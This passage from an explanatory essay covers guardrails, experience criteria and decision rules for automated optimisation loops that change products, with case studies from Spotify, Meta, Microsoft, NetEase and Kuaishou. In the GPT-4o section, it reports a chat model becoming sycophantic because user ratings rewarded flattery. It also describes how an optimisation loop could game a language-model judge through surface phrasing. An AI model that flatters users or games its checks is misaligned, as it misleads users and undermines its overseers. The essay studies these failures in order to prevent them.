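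Real metrics seem closer to the independent case. In *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (2026), Schultzberg analysed 1,296 Spotify experiments and found that the correlation between metrics in the same experiment was typically close to zero. The median experiment had four guardrails. At 80% power each, a harmless change would pass all of them 41% of the time. Some of the experiments were rollouts, which have no success metric and depend on the guardrails alone.

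The third condition matters when a margin is wide. Suppose a change really lowers the recipe app's retention by 0.2 points and the test has 500,000 users in each group. The change passes the non-inferiority test 92% of the time, since the harm is well inside the margin. If the operator also rejects any change that shows a statistically significant fall, at the same 5% level, only 35% of such changes get through. Schultzberg and colleagues recommend running both tests because experimenters find margins hard to choose and may set them too wide.

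These error rates apply to one attempt, and a loop can make many. A change that worsens the guardrail metric by exactly 0.5 points has a 5% chance of passing. If the loop tries 20 slightly different versions, each in a new test, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Alcain and colleagues call this the "safe" winner's curse. They suggest pulling noisy estimates towards the average of past launches, much as Amazon's scoring rule does for gains, but leave that for future work.

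### Harms the metrics miss

A guardrail limits only what it measures. If the recipe app has guardrails for retention, revenue and speed, a change that makes its recipes less healthy can pass all three. Adding metrics helps only with harms that somebody has thought of and can measure.

A metric can also exist but fail to respond to changes in the product. *Through the looking glass*, a guide to non-inferiority in medicine, points out that a trial that cannot tell a good drug from a bad one will usually fail to prove that a new drug is better, but may well conclude that it is no worse. It adds that non-inferiority trials have no internal check for this problem. A broken complaints counter would likewise show no difference between two versions of an app, so every change would pass that guardrail.

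Operators can check for this fault by deliberately making the product slightly worse and seeing whether the guardrail moves. Bing, for example, tested less relevant search results, and sessions per user fell. Such tests harm some users, so they should be small and rare.

Dilution can also hide harm. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if only 10% of patients switch to the other treatment, the chance of wrongly declaring a drug non-inferior can rise from 2.5% to 8–10%. In the same way, people who use an app on two devices may see both versions. More often, most of the treatment group never reaches the changed screen. If one subscriber in ten opens it and retention among them falls by 3 points, overall retention falls by only 0.3 points, which is inside the margin. The operator should also compare the people in both groups who reached that screen, provided the change does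 not affect who gets there.

### The margin as an allowance

A team of people may treat a margin as an emergency limit and stay well away from it, but an optimiser gains nothing by doing so. Suppose each extra weekly reminder raises the recipe app's renewals by 0.4% and complaints by 2%, and the guardrail allows 10% more complaints. The loop does best by sending five extra reminders, which uses up the whole allowance, even if the operator meant 10% as an alarming level.

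In *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5 repeatedly revise the procedure an AI agent uses to decide whether a drug product delivers its active substance in the same way as a reference product. Claude's task was to make the agent recognise equivalent products more often, and the procedure's false-positive rate had to stay below about 4.5%. The starting procedure was a cautious test with a false-positive rate of at most 3.0%. The final version had a rate of 4.3%, so the revisions used most of the increase the limit allowed.

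Detecting more true cases directly increases false positives, so that aim was bound to conflict with limiting them. If a guardrail metric does not conflict with the loop's primary outcome, letting the metric worsen does nothing to improve that outcome. Where the two do conflict, the operator should set the margin at a loss it would accept permanently.

### How small losses add up

A margin applies to one test, but users experience the combined effect of all launches. If 20 launches each reduce retention by a relative 0.5%, retention falls by about 9.5% (1 − 0.995²⁰), from 40% to 36.2%. Each launch lowers it by only about 0.2 points, well within the margin of 0.5 points.

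Medical researchers call this erosion *bio-creep*. It happens when a slightly worse drug passes a non-inferiority trial and then becomes the standard for the next one. Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, examined the margins and sizes of 174 trials. They estimated that in the median trial, a treatment declared non-inferior had a 56% chance of being worse than the old one. That figure assumes that 69% of the new treatments tested were worse. If half were worse, the average chance would be 36%, so the trials remove some inferior treatments but far from all.

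Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated the problem for diagnostic software that its developer keeps updating. Each update made one of two accuracy measures worse by 2.5 points, within the allowed margin of 5, and the other better by 1.25. When a policy compared each update only with the latest approved version, both measures fell from about 79% to 72%. They ended at about 78% under a policy that required each update to be acceptable compared with every version approved so far and limited the expected number of bad approvals.

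Comparing updates only with the original version also held accuracy at 78% in that simulation. In another, where the updates first improved and then alternately declined and recovered, accuracy started at 70% and ended at only 75%, compared with 80% under the stricter policy. A fixed baseline prevents the product from becoming worse than it started, but it lets later changes undo earlier gains.

When the updates were large improvements, the stricter policy averaged about 75% accuracy over the whole run, compared with 77% for the policy that looked only at the latest version. Feng and colleagues doubt that an automatic policy can control errors indefinitely and still approve good changes quickly. They suggest a thorough review by experts every couple of years.

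### Holdout groups and cumulative budgets

The cumulative holdback that can check a proxy can also measure erosion. This *holdout group* goes without the loop's changes for perhaps six months, and comparing it with everyone else gives the total effect of all the launches. The recipe app would need about 742,000 subscribers in each group to rule out a single loss of 0.2 points, but with only 10,000 people in a holdout and far more outside it, the app could measure the accumulated loss of 3.8 points to within about one point either way.

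Adding up the results of the individual tests is a poor substitute. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) points out that using the measured effects directly gives a biased estimate of a decision rule's total effect, no matter how many experiments are included. The bias is worse when the tests are noisy.

You can't tell from a holdout which launch did the damage, and the people in it miss every improvement, including protective ones. Direct evidence for using holdouts to measure the combined effect of many launches is also limited. Long-running groups have caught effects that short tests missed, as with Facebook's notifications, but those cases involved single changes. The argument for measuring many launches this way rests mainly on the arithmetic.

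A *cumulative budget* acts earlier, by limiting the total loss since a fixed date. The recipe app could allow a loss of one point of retention a year and count each launch's expected loss towards that limit. Ten launches with an expected loss of 0.10 points each would use up the budget, and the loop would then have to stop or find changes that raise retention. This method is cautious, because a launch with no measured effect still adds 0.08 points to the total in a test with 119,000 users per group. A holdout can later correct the total by showing how much retention the app has actually lost.

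Sun and colleagues tested a related budget that limits mistakes rather than losses. They wanted to keep the chance of *ever* adopting a procedure with too many false positives below 0.5%, however many revisions Claude proposed. The rth revision gets a share of that risk proportional to 1/r², so the first gets about 0.24% and the tenth 0.0024%. The shares shrink quickly enough that their sum never exceeds the total. The validator freezes each revision and tests it on newly simulated data, so Claude cannot tune it to old cases.

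In their second example, Claude revised the rule by which an agent decides whether to launch a product feature after an A/B test. The results come from 20 runs of each method:

| How the system accepted revisions | Highest rate of false launches |
|---|---|
| All of them | 18.3% |
| Those that detected good features more often | 81.7% |
| Those that passed validation under the budget | 4.4% |

The second row describes an optimisation loop with no guardrail. Under the budget, the resulting rules still kept 96% of the power that the best valid revisions would have achieved. Claude once proposed checking the results every day, which would have raised the rate of false launches to 17%. After the validator rejected this, Claude devised a rule that allowed early launches only on very strong evidence. The guarantee covers only the kinds of data that the validator simulates, so an operator would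 have to add simulations as the product changes.

### CORAL's cost budget

Azhar, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CORAL*, describe a system at Meta that cannot break its main limit. Every three days, a language model reviews how parts of a live recommender have performed and proposes new settings. The formal problem is

$$\max_s J_t(s) \quad \text{subject to} \quad c_t(s) \le B$$

where J is engagement, c the operating cost of the settings s, and B a fixed budget. A separate program then checks the proposal. If it costs too much, the program replaces it with the closest settings that fit the budget. Suppose three sources of videos may supply 300 candidates in total and the model asks for 140, 120 and 70. That is 30 too many, so the program could take 10 from each and deploy 130, 110 and 60. The model can argue for any split it likes, but it can't overspend.

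On a video service, CORAL divided such a budget among the sources. Its first proposal did not significantly change the number of viewing sessions, and its second overcorrected. After several more cycles, sessions rose by 0.16% and watch time by 0.15% at no extra serving cost. Sessions among new users with little history rose by 0.23% with separate settings for different kinds of users.

On another service, CORAL set how much computing to use for each segment of users. It saved millions of dollars a year, and a second round increased the savings by 44%. Azhar and colleagues describe engagement as "statistically unchanged" but give no margin or interval, which is the weak kind of evidence discussed above. The test involved millions of users, so a large average loss is unlikely. But CORAL saves money by using less computing for segments where more would add little engagement, and engagement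 could fall in those segments without showing in the average. A guardrail for each of them would be a better check.

The budget protects Meta's servers and spending but not users from the pursuit of engagement, because settings that keep people watching longer than they want can cost no more to run. Azhar and colleagues list "safety constraints" among the guardrails that should gradually replace human supervision, but do not specify any.

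CORAL can guarantee that its limit holds because a program can calculate the cost of a configuration before deploying it. An operator could cap the number of ads or night-time notifications per person in the same way. Nobody can calculate in advance how many people will leave or regret the time they spent, so limits on those effects depend on tests and on asking users.

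## Experience criteria: conditions that usage data cannot show

A guardrail limits a number in the usage data, while an experience criterion sets a condition on how the product treats its users. Suppose the recipe app's operator worries that subscribers can't get out. It could adopt the guardrail "cancellations may not fall by more than 2%", or the criterion "leaving takes no more steps than joining". The table applies both to three illustrative changes:

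| Change | Cancellations | Steps to join | Steps to leave | Guardrail | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better recipe search | −5% | 3 | 3 | Fails | Passes |
| Two more screens before cancelling | −1.5% | 3 | 5 | Passes | Fails |
| Cancel link in pale grey | −6% | 3 | 3 | Fails | Passes |

Cancellations can fall because people like the app more or because they can't find how to cancel. The guardrail doesn't distinguish between these causes, so it blocks the better search. The criterion detects the extra screens, and would almost certainly have detected Amazon's six-click cancellation process, but it does not detect the grey link because the number of steps is unchanged. An operator therefore has some reason to use both the guardrail and the criterion.

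Kerry Rodden, Hilary Hutchinson and Xin Fu published an early framework of this kind at Google in 2010. Its name, HEART, stands for happiness, engagement, adoption, retention and task success. Logs supply most of these, but happiness has to come from surveys. HEART lists things to measure, so an operator who wants a criterion must add a minimum acceptable level. This level can be hard to set. When Google redesigned its personalised home page, iGoogle, satisfaction fell and then recovered as people got used to the change, so a short test with a strict minimum might have rejected the new design.

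Experience criteria take four main forms, which differ a great deal in speed and cost:

| Form | Example for the recipe app | Time per change | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| User survey | At least 60% say this week's suggestions suited them | Days to weeks | Thousands of interruptions |
| Expert review | A dietitian finds no misleading health claims | Hours to days | Reviewers' time |
| Language model as judge | A model finds no false urgency, given a written standard | Seconds to minutes | Checking the judge |
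| Fixed rule | Leaving takes no more steps than joining | Almost none, if a program can check it | Good changes that break the rule |

### Asking users

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with specialists from seven large platforms. It distinguishes *item-level* surveys, which ask about one post or video, from *user-level* surveys, which ask about the product as a whole. Platforms usually put item-level questions to a random sample of people, whereas likes and comments come disproportionately from a small, very active minority.

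Few people answer any given survey, so platforms train models to predict what everyone else would have answered. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes one such system for short videos. Each day Facebook asks randomly chosen viewers how well a video matches their interests, on a scale from 1 to 5. A small model uses the main ranking model's predictions to estimate the chance that a viewer would be satisfied with a video. Facebook gives videos with high estimates a modest boost and demotes those with low ones. The estimates are right 71.5% of the time, compared with 59.5% for the rule of thumb that Facebook used before. One platform at the workshop reported a correlation of only about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers.

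Once the answers feed into the ranking, they become part of what the system optimises. An operator who wants an independent check should therefore ask a different survey question, keep its answers out of the training data, and compare the actual answers in the treatment and control groups. If 60% of subscribers say the suggestions suited them, ruling out a fall of 2 percentage points takes about 7,400 answers per group, by the same formula as for a non-inferiority test. If one person in 20 replies, the app has to ask about 148,000 people in each group. A loop running 100 experiments a week would have to send nearly 30 million survey requests a week. Surveys are more practical for testing a few finalists, or the combined effect of a month's launches.

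Survey response rates can be very low. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) describes a newsletter platform that needed surveys to learn about readers who skim the headlines without clicking, but its short weekly surveys drew very little response. Operators can give more weight to answers from underrepresented groups, such as new users, but they can't correct for a difference that nobody records. For example, people who are fed up with an app may be the ones who dismiss its surveys.

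Answers also depend on how a question is worded. Cunningham and colleagues report that several workshop participants often got very different answers depending on whether they asked if a post angered the reader or would anger others. Participants also found it hard to get answers other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. YouTube responded with a scale from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding", with three grades of praise in between. A company can abuse this sensitivity by trying out questions until one supports a decision it has already made.

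*Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared three survey questions on a large social media platform, with at least 58,000 answers to each. The first asked whether a video matched the viewer's interests, the second whether it was worth their time, and the third how likely they were to return for more posts like it. Only the third noticeably improved predictions of who would come back the next day, raising accuracy from 78% to 83%. The paper treats this as an advantage, and it is one for a company that wants retention. But it also makes the answer a surrogate for retention. Someone who can't stop watching a feed might truthfully answer "very likely". The operator has to ask something like the second question to find out whether that person is glad to keep watching, even though the answer doesn't noticeably help predict their return.

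Answers to user-level surveys barely change in response to product changes. Most ranking changes affect overall satisfaction too little for a test to detect, and effects on well-being or polarisation are typically below 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. One platform advised that "a narrow scope works" for such surveys. When Instagram hid like counts in an internal study, reports of negative social comparison fell by 2%, but general well-being did not change. The recipe app would probably learn more from "Did you find something you could cook tonight?" than from "Are you happy with the app?"

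### Reviewers

Reviewers can compare what happened with what should have happened, which users often can't do. *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) describes how Microsoft uses reviewers for web search. Trained judges watch recordings of complete search sessions and decide whether the person succeeded, and each session receives at least two judgements. The judges can count a search without a click as a success, whereas click metrics cannot. In a sample weighted towards difficult sessions, 53.2% of the searches without a click had succeeded, while 6.5% of those with a click had failed.

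Judges can't watch millions of sessions, so Microsoft trained a model to predict their verdicts from clicks, scrolling, time on the page and rephrased queries. The model classifies sessions with a *balanced accuracy* (the average of its success rates on good and on bad sessions) of 0.68, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The team checked a score based on these predictions against 12 experiments that had significantly changed sessions per user, a measure that Bing trusts but that is slow to respond. The two measures moved in the same direction in seven experiments and in opposite directions in one, and the new score did not change significantly in the other four. Across about 4,000 experiments, the new score changed significantly about 2.5 times as often as sessions per user.

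The judges' verdicts are an experience criterion. The model's predictions are again a proxy, because they come from usage data, though human judgement gives them a better foundation than most proxies have. Microsoft uses the score alongside other measures and doesn't use it when a redesign changes which signals are available, which would happen often in a loop that rearranges pages. The judges also don't ask anyone whether the search succeeded, and a person who believes a wrong answer and leaves looks the same on video as one who got the right answer.

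### Language models as judges

A language model can check a page or a message against a written standard in seconds. Participants in Cunningham and colleagues' workshop mostly speculated about this use, but researchers have since used models to judge posts in live feeds. In one experiment, a model estimated whether both Republicans and Democrats would find a post valuable.

A judge's verdict can depend more on the form of an answer than on its substance. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used Claude Opus 4.5 to classify whether chatbot answers took decisions away from users. On review, they found that it sometimes classified answers differently for no apparent reason. It also classified answers with identical advice differently when one added a phrase such as "but you know best". That distinction may be legitimate, but an optimisation loop could exploit it. For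 example, a cancellation page might pass a rule against pressure by placing "It's your choice" above the same guilt-inducing text.

Even an accurate judge lets some bad pages through. If a loop proposes 30 manipulative pages and the judge misses one in ten, about three reach the A/B test, where they may well beat the honest versions. People therefore need to check a random sample of the pages the judge approves. If they find no violations in a sample of 300, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of approved pages break the standard.

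Models can also simulate users. *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (2026) describes twelve industry cases that used simulated customers. In one, about 98% of them reached the sign-up page but only about 1% said they would register, and their explanations mentioned identity checks and how long the company would keep their documents. The paper treats such explanations as hypotheses to test on real people, which seems right because simulated customers have no personal documents at risk.

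### Fixed rules and principles

In *My Fitbit Buzzed and I Understood Enshittification*, the software engineer Kent Beck argues for rules that no test result can override. He starts with his fitness watch, which began buzzing during walks to tell him that he seemed to be exercising. He imagines a product owner who has to prove that automatic exercise detection works, so she adds a notification and counts the responses. When users complain, she adds a setting to turn it off, but leaves the notification on by default because that keeps the numbers up. Each step makes sense for the person taking it, but together they make the watch more annoying.

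Beck argues against trying to measure the annoyance as well. He considers a messaging app with a call button that people keep touching by mistake. The company could subtract calls that end immediately from the total, but he thinks such corrections would never end. People whose jobs depend on the numbers will find a way around each new one, until nobody understands what a good result looks like. He proposes principles instead, such as not interrupting users unless they have asked to be interrupted. He concedes that an A/B test will favour the version that breaks the principle, and that holding to it "feels arbitrary".

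Beck is guessing about what happened inside Fitbit, but the mechanism he describes resembles an optimisation loop, which uses a large number of trials in place of a product owner's ingenuity. But his argument against adding metrics goes too far. Counting calls that end within two seconds would help a team find a badly placed button, whether or not the team also rewarded anyone based on the count.

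His principles also differ in how easily a loop could follow them. A program can check before any test that no notification goes out without the user's consent. But "Don't optimize for engagement when engagement means annoyance" requires somebody to decide when that is the case. It is an instruction to a reviewer, and an operator who gave it to a loop unchanged would be relying on the model's interpretation.

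Rules that a program can check have their own faults. A loop could satisfy "leaving takes no more steps than joining" by adding steps to joining, although its conversion target would discourage that. The rule would also block a useful extra screen that warns departing subscribers to download their saved recipes. An operator can allow such exceptions, provided that only a person can grant them.

### What happens when platforms rank by other signals

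Ranking posts by predicted engagement is much better for retention than showing them in chronological order. Cunningham and colleagues don't dispute this, but they argue that platforms can raise retention further by adding other signals, such as quality scores and surveys. In 2024 they knew of no clear public evidence that item-level surveys had this effect. The two Meta projects have since provided some, although both reports come from Meta itself.

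Stray, Baker and colleagues ran the largest independent test, reported in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026). They recruited 9,386 American adults who used Facebook, Reddit or X on a desktop computer and had them install a browser extension. For up to six months around the 2024 presidential election, the extension left a control group's feeds alone and changed everyone else's in one of five ways. Two versions moved constructive posts up, and one of these also moved hostile posts down. A third replaced political posts with ones that a model predicted would interest both parties. A fourth showed posts that challenged political stereotypes, and a fifth added news from 95 credible sources.

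The table sets their combined results beside those from the platforms:

| Signal added to the ranking | Effect on use or retention | Effect on what users reported |
|---|---|---|
| Interest survey on Facebook Reels (Meta) | Engagement +5.2%; retention up, no figure given | High ratings +5.4%, low ratings −6.84% |
| "Likely to return" survey (Bakhshi and colleagues) | Sessions per user +0.03% (±0.026) | "Not interested" −2.6%, reported content −1.36% |
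| Lower scores for tabloid-style videos on YouTube (Cunningham and colleagues) | Watch time −0.5% after three weeks, above the holdout group after three months | Not given |
| Five prosocial rankings (Stray and colleagues) | Minutes a day: Facebook −0.37, Reddit −0.20, X +0.32 | Experience index −0.038 standard deviations |

In the second row, complaints fell far more than sessions rose. Asking people what they want may do more to remove posts they dislike than to make them return more often, which would still be worthwhile. The Reels figures look stronger, but Meta gives no intervals for them. If the high and low ratings come from the same interest question whose answers the model learned to predict, they are also the figures most likely to improve.

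As their designers intended, the prosocial rankings narrowed the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other one, but only by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, and the study found no effect on well-being. The added news and the posts challenging stereotypes accounted for most of the decline in reported experience. The version that promoted constructive posts and demoted hostile ones reduced polarisation without a significant decline.

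The rise in time on X suggests that its existing ranking was not maximising time spent, so a better feed there need not cost the company anything. On Facebook and Reddit, time spent fell slightly. The extension couldn't change the mobile apps, where people do most of their scrolling, or test how creators would respond if a whole platform changed its ranking. Stray and colleagues expect that including mobile apps and creators' responses would make the reduction in polarisation larger. It may also make the decline in users' experience larger.

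### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, because it had tested well, despite a warning from the company's own reviewers. OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers with several reward signals and making high-scoring answers more likely. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding back *sycophancy*, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them.

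Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, reconstructed the decision for The New York Times from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers had built many versions of the update and tested a handful on live users. Users preferred the answers from one version, known as HH, and were more likely to return daily when they had it. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then gave HH what the company called a "vibe check" and found that it flattered people extravagantly and did too much to keep them talking.

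The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI writes that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, though some testers worried more about tone and style and some said the model "felt" slightly off. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, citing three employees, report that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts say that OpenAI's release process had no sycophancy test and that the company launched the model because the numbers were good.

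The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day, and users complained at once. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea and got the reply that it had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day. That version, GG, wasn't free of sycophancy either. It was one of the last couple of updates, which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had complained were too sycophantic. The company kept it because going back further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

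OpenAI said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as grounds for blocking a launch even when A/B tests looked good. It would add sycophancy tests to the release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before its release. It also promised to explain known limitations when it released an update.

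OpenAI already had a suitable criterion, because its Model Spec, a published description of how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy. But the release process did not measure sycophancy, and the reviewers who noticed the problem could not stop the launch. Whether such reviewers should have a veto is unclear, because nobody has published how often they feel uneasy about a release that turns out fine, and a loop that stopped at every vague doubt would launch very little. With a specific test for sycophancy, the reviewers could have justified their objection more easily when the other metrics were good than they could with a feeling that something was off.

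The pressure to increase usage continued. GPT-5, released in August 2025, validated users less, and some found it cold. In October the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included a 5% increase in daily active users by the end of the year.

### A satisfaction score is also a proxy

The thumbs-up signal in OpenAI's GPT-4o update recorded whether people liked an answer, much as a survey does, so it was not a crude measure of engagement. But people liked being flattered. In the earlier notation, a rating M is the true value G plus a discrepancy ξ, and flattery increases ξ.

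*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either affirmed them or did not. Those who talked to the affirming chatbot became about 25% more convinced that they were in the right and about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Across the experiments, people rated the affirming answers as better, trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again. Asking participants whether the chatbot was fair would not have exposed the problem, because they rated the two kinds of answer as about equally objective (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, in Fortune).

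Sharma and colleagues found a similar pattern in more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated. They looked for conversations that could leave someone with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions that did not reflect their own values. Severe cases occur in fewer than one in a thousand ordinary conversations. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which a user had visibly adopted a false belief. The share was well below average when users regretted acting on the chatbot's words, for instance by sending a message it had written.

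These are correlations, and people who rate conversations may not resemble those who don't. Still, the difference between the last two groups suggests that ratings reflect harm once the user has noticed it, so asking immediately will miss harms that take longer to notice. The recipe app would do better to ask on Friday which of the week's dinners people cooked than to ask on Monday whether they liked the plan. The operator also needs reviewers to look for harms that people may never notice, such as a false belief.

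### Who decides what counts as good treatment?

Experience criteria are subjective, but so are the weights in a combined score or the choice of clicks over sessions, and writing a criterion down at least lets others see where the judgement lies. A more serious objection is that experience criteria are paternalistic. The researchers in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge decided that less polarisation would be good for people, but those people reported a slightly worse experience.

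The charge doesn't apply equally to all criteria. Rules that make leaving as easy as joining, require clear prices or ban invented reviews help people to act on their own preferences, whatever those are. A limit on political anger or late-night viewing replaces the user's choice with the operator's, and needs a better justification. A rule against flattery falls between these, because flattery can please people while depriving them of the honest opinion they asked for.

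An operator could let users make some of the choices it would otherwise make for them. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement about the GPT-4o update, OpenAI pointed out that a single default could not suit 500 million weekly users, and it later let people pick ChatGPT's personality. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) mentions a tool by Kolluri and colleagues that lets people re-rank their social media feeds by 78 values, such as wisdom and usefulness. Feed controls like this may have less effect than they appear to. In the experiments of *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), the posts came from Twitter's engagement-ranked feed, which the researchers considered a realistic model of how a company would add value-based ranking. Users would then be rearranging posts that the engagement ranking had already selected.

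Most people also leave the settings alone. Cunningham and colleagues report that on most platforms only a few per cent use ranking controls, though one platform increased participation as much as tenfold by making them easier to find. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, 0.72% of users hid like counts when they had to choose to, while 35% left them hidden when that was the default. The default therefore determined whether about a third of users saw like counts, and Meta had to choose a default.

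## Combining outcome, guardrails and criteria in one decision rule

A test produces several numbers and perhaps a reviewer's verdict, which the loop has to combine into a single decision to keep or reject the change. A *decision rule* specifies in advance how to combine them. Schultzberg and colleagues warn that without a written rule, different teams in the same company can hold themselves to different standards. Similarly, an agent has to improvise if its prompt lists metrics without specifying how much of one to trade for another.

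### One choice under four rules

Suppose the recipe app's primary outcome is the number of dinners its subscribers cook. The loop has built three new versions of the weekly plan page and can keep only one. The operator also tracks refunds, and reviewers check one experience criterion, that the page makes no false claims of urgency. The effects are illustrative, and for now we can treat them as exact:

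| Version | Dinners cooked | Refunds | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: subscribers can order boxes of ingredients | +3.0% | +9% | Met |
| B: a countdown falsely warns that the plan will expire | +1.2% | +1% | Failed |
| C: swapping a recipe takes fewer taps | +0.6% | 0% | Met |

If only dinners count, A wins. A *weighted sum* also charges for harm:

$$S = y - \sum_k w_k h_k$$

Here y is the gain in the outcome, h_k is the amount by which guardrail metric k gets worse, and w_k is that metric's weight. If refunds have a weight of 0.2, A scores 3.0 − 1.8 = 1.2 and still ranks first. At 0.3, A scores only 0.3, and B ranks first with 0.9. The top option changes from A to B at a weight of 0.225, and from B to C at 0.6. An operator may be certain that refunds matter and still have no good reason to prefer 0.3 to 0.2.

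The weighted sum assumes that the ninth percentage point of extra refunds is as bad as the first, and that a big enough gain makes up for any harm. It can also reject a sensible compromise. For example, a version D with 1.5% more dinners and 4% more refunds would need a weight above 0.3 to beat A and below 0.1 to beat B, so no weight selects it, even though no other version is better on both measures.

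*Maximisation under constraints* is a veto rule. It takes the largest gain among the changes that stay within every margin m_k and meet every criterion c_j:

$$\max\; y \quad \text{subject to} \quad h_k \le m_k \;\text{for all } k, \quad c_j = 1 \;\text{for all } j$$

A 2% limit on the rise in refunds removes A and leaves B as the winner. Adding the criterion removes B as well, so C wins. Under this rule, a 1.9% rise in refunds does no harm and no gain could justify a 2.1% rise. Hardly anyone believes that literally, but the rule at least lets the operator see that choosing C over A gives up 2.4 points of cooked dinners, and ask whether the limits are worth that loss.

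A *strict priority order* ranks the measures and looks at a lower one only to break a tie on those above it. Version x beats version x′ if

$$g_i(x) > g_i(x') \quad \text{at the first measure } i \text{ on which they differ}$$

where a higher g is better. With the criterion first, refunds second and dinners third, C wins. If refunds and dinners change places, A wins. The rule assumes that the smallest loss on a higher measure outweighs any gain on a lower one. Measured effects almost never tie exactly, so in practice everything below the first numerical measure drops out.

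Treating near-equal results as ties creates a different problem. Suppose the rule compares dinners first, treats differences below 2 points as ties, and breaks ties by choosing the version with fewer refunds. B then replaces A, because 1.2 is within 2 points of 3.0 and B causes fewer refunds. C replaces B for the same reason. But A beats C by 2.4 points and replaces it, so a loop that compares each candidate with the current version could keep cycling through the three versions.

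*Exchange with escalation* uses a weighted score for ordinary trade-offs and sends the doubtful ones to a person. It needs two limits for each guardrail, a threshold m_k for concern and a higher limit H_k for severe harm:

$$\text{decision} = \begin{cases} \text{reject} & \text{if } h_k > H_k \text{ for any } k, \text{ or } S \le 0 \\ \text{ask a person} & \text{otherwise, if } h_k > m_k \text{ for any } k \text{ or a criterion fails} \\ \text{keep} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

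With a threshold of 2%, a severe limit of 10% and a weight of 0.3, the loop can keep C on its own but must refer A and B to a person. This rule assumes that gains can offset moderate harm but not severe harm, and that the person reviewing the referred cases has the time and independence to judge them well.

| Rule | A | B | C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome alone | 3.0 | 1.2 | 0.6 | A |
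| Weighted sum, refunds at 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | A |
| Weighted sum, refunds at 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | B |
| Refund limit of 2% | Out | 1.2 | 0.6 | B |
| Refund limit and criterion | Out | Out | 0.6 | C |
| Priority: criterion, refunds, dinners | Second | Out | First | C |
| Exchange with escalation | Ask | Ask | Keep | C, unless a person prefers A or B |

### AutoLR's veto

NetEase's system improves the recommendation models of DASHEN, the company's gaming-community app. Engineers fix a score s for each session, a weighted combination of offline measures related to clicks and watch time. According to *AutoLR*, an ordinary program then compares the score of the changed model with that of the current one. If Δ is the difference, the program decides as follows:

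$$\text{action} = \begin{cases} \text{DISCARD} & \text{if any protected metric worsens by more than its allowance} \\ \text{KEEP} & \text{otherwise, if } \Delta \ge \tau_{\text{keep}} \\ \text{PACK} & \text{otherwise, if } \Delta \ge \tau_{\text{pack}} \\ \text{DISCARD} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

KEEP makes the changed code the starting point for later experiments, while PACK stores a smaller gain without doing so. The system uses a weighted sum to measure success and a veto to limit harm. NetEase's engineers modelled the veto on their own launch meetings, where a good headline result does not make up for damage to a protected metric. They also wanted language models to propose changes but not to decide which ones stay.

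An audit of several months of logs found 1,586 completed evaluations. Nine launches followed, and their reported effects add up to +5.75% in the share of users who consume content, +10.83% in consumption time and +5.55% in content views. *AutoLR* presents these sums as descriptive, since the launches differed, and gives no confidence intervals. It's also unclear how often the veto mattered, because usable guardrail records survive for only part of one of the two feeds. Those records include high-scoring candidates that the veto blocked.

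### AgentX's exchange score

Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, built AgentX to run the whole process up to live A/B tests. Its engineers worried that strict vetoes would reject good changes because of noise. This concern is reasonable because a harmless change is likely to fail at least one of many guardrails by chance.

*AgentX* describes three ways of avoiding this. Each part of the business has its own guardrails, and a few others apply everywhere. The system combines several business objectives into a "lifetime-value exchange score", so one bad number need not block a change. Most thresholds are "attention signals" that send a change to human review. Severe deterioration still blocks a change, but a change with a large benefit and moderate harm can go ahead if reviewers accept the trade-off. Kuaishou has not published the score's formula, its weights or the boundary between moderate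 and severe harm.

One of the agent's prompts is stricter than this policy. For experiments that cover both of Kuaishou's platforms, a guardrail violation on either platform blocks a KEEP decision.

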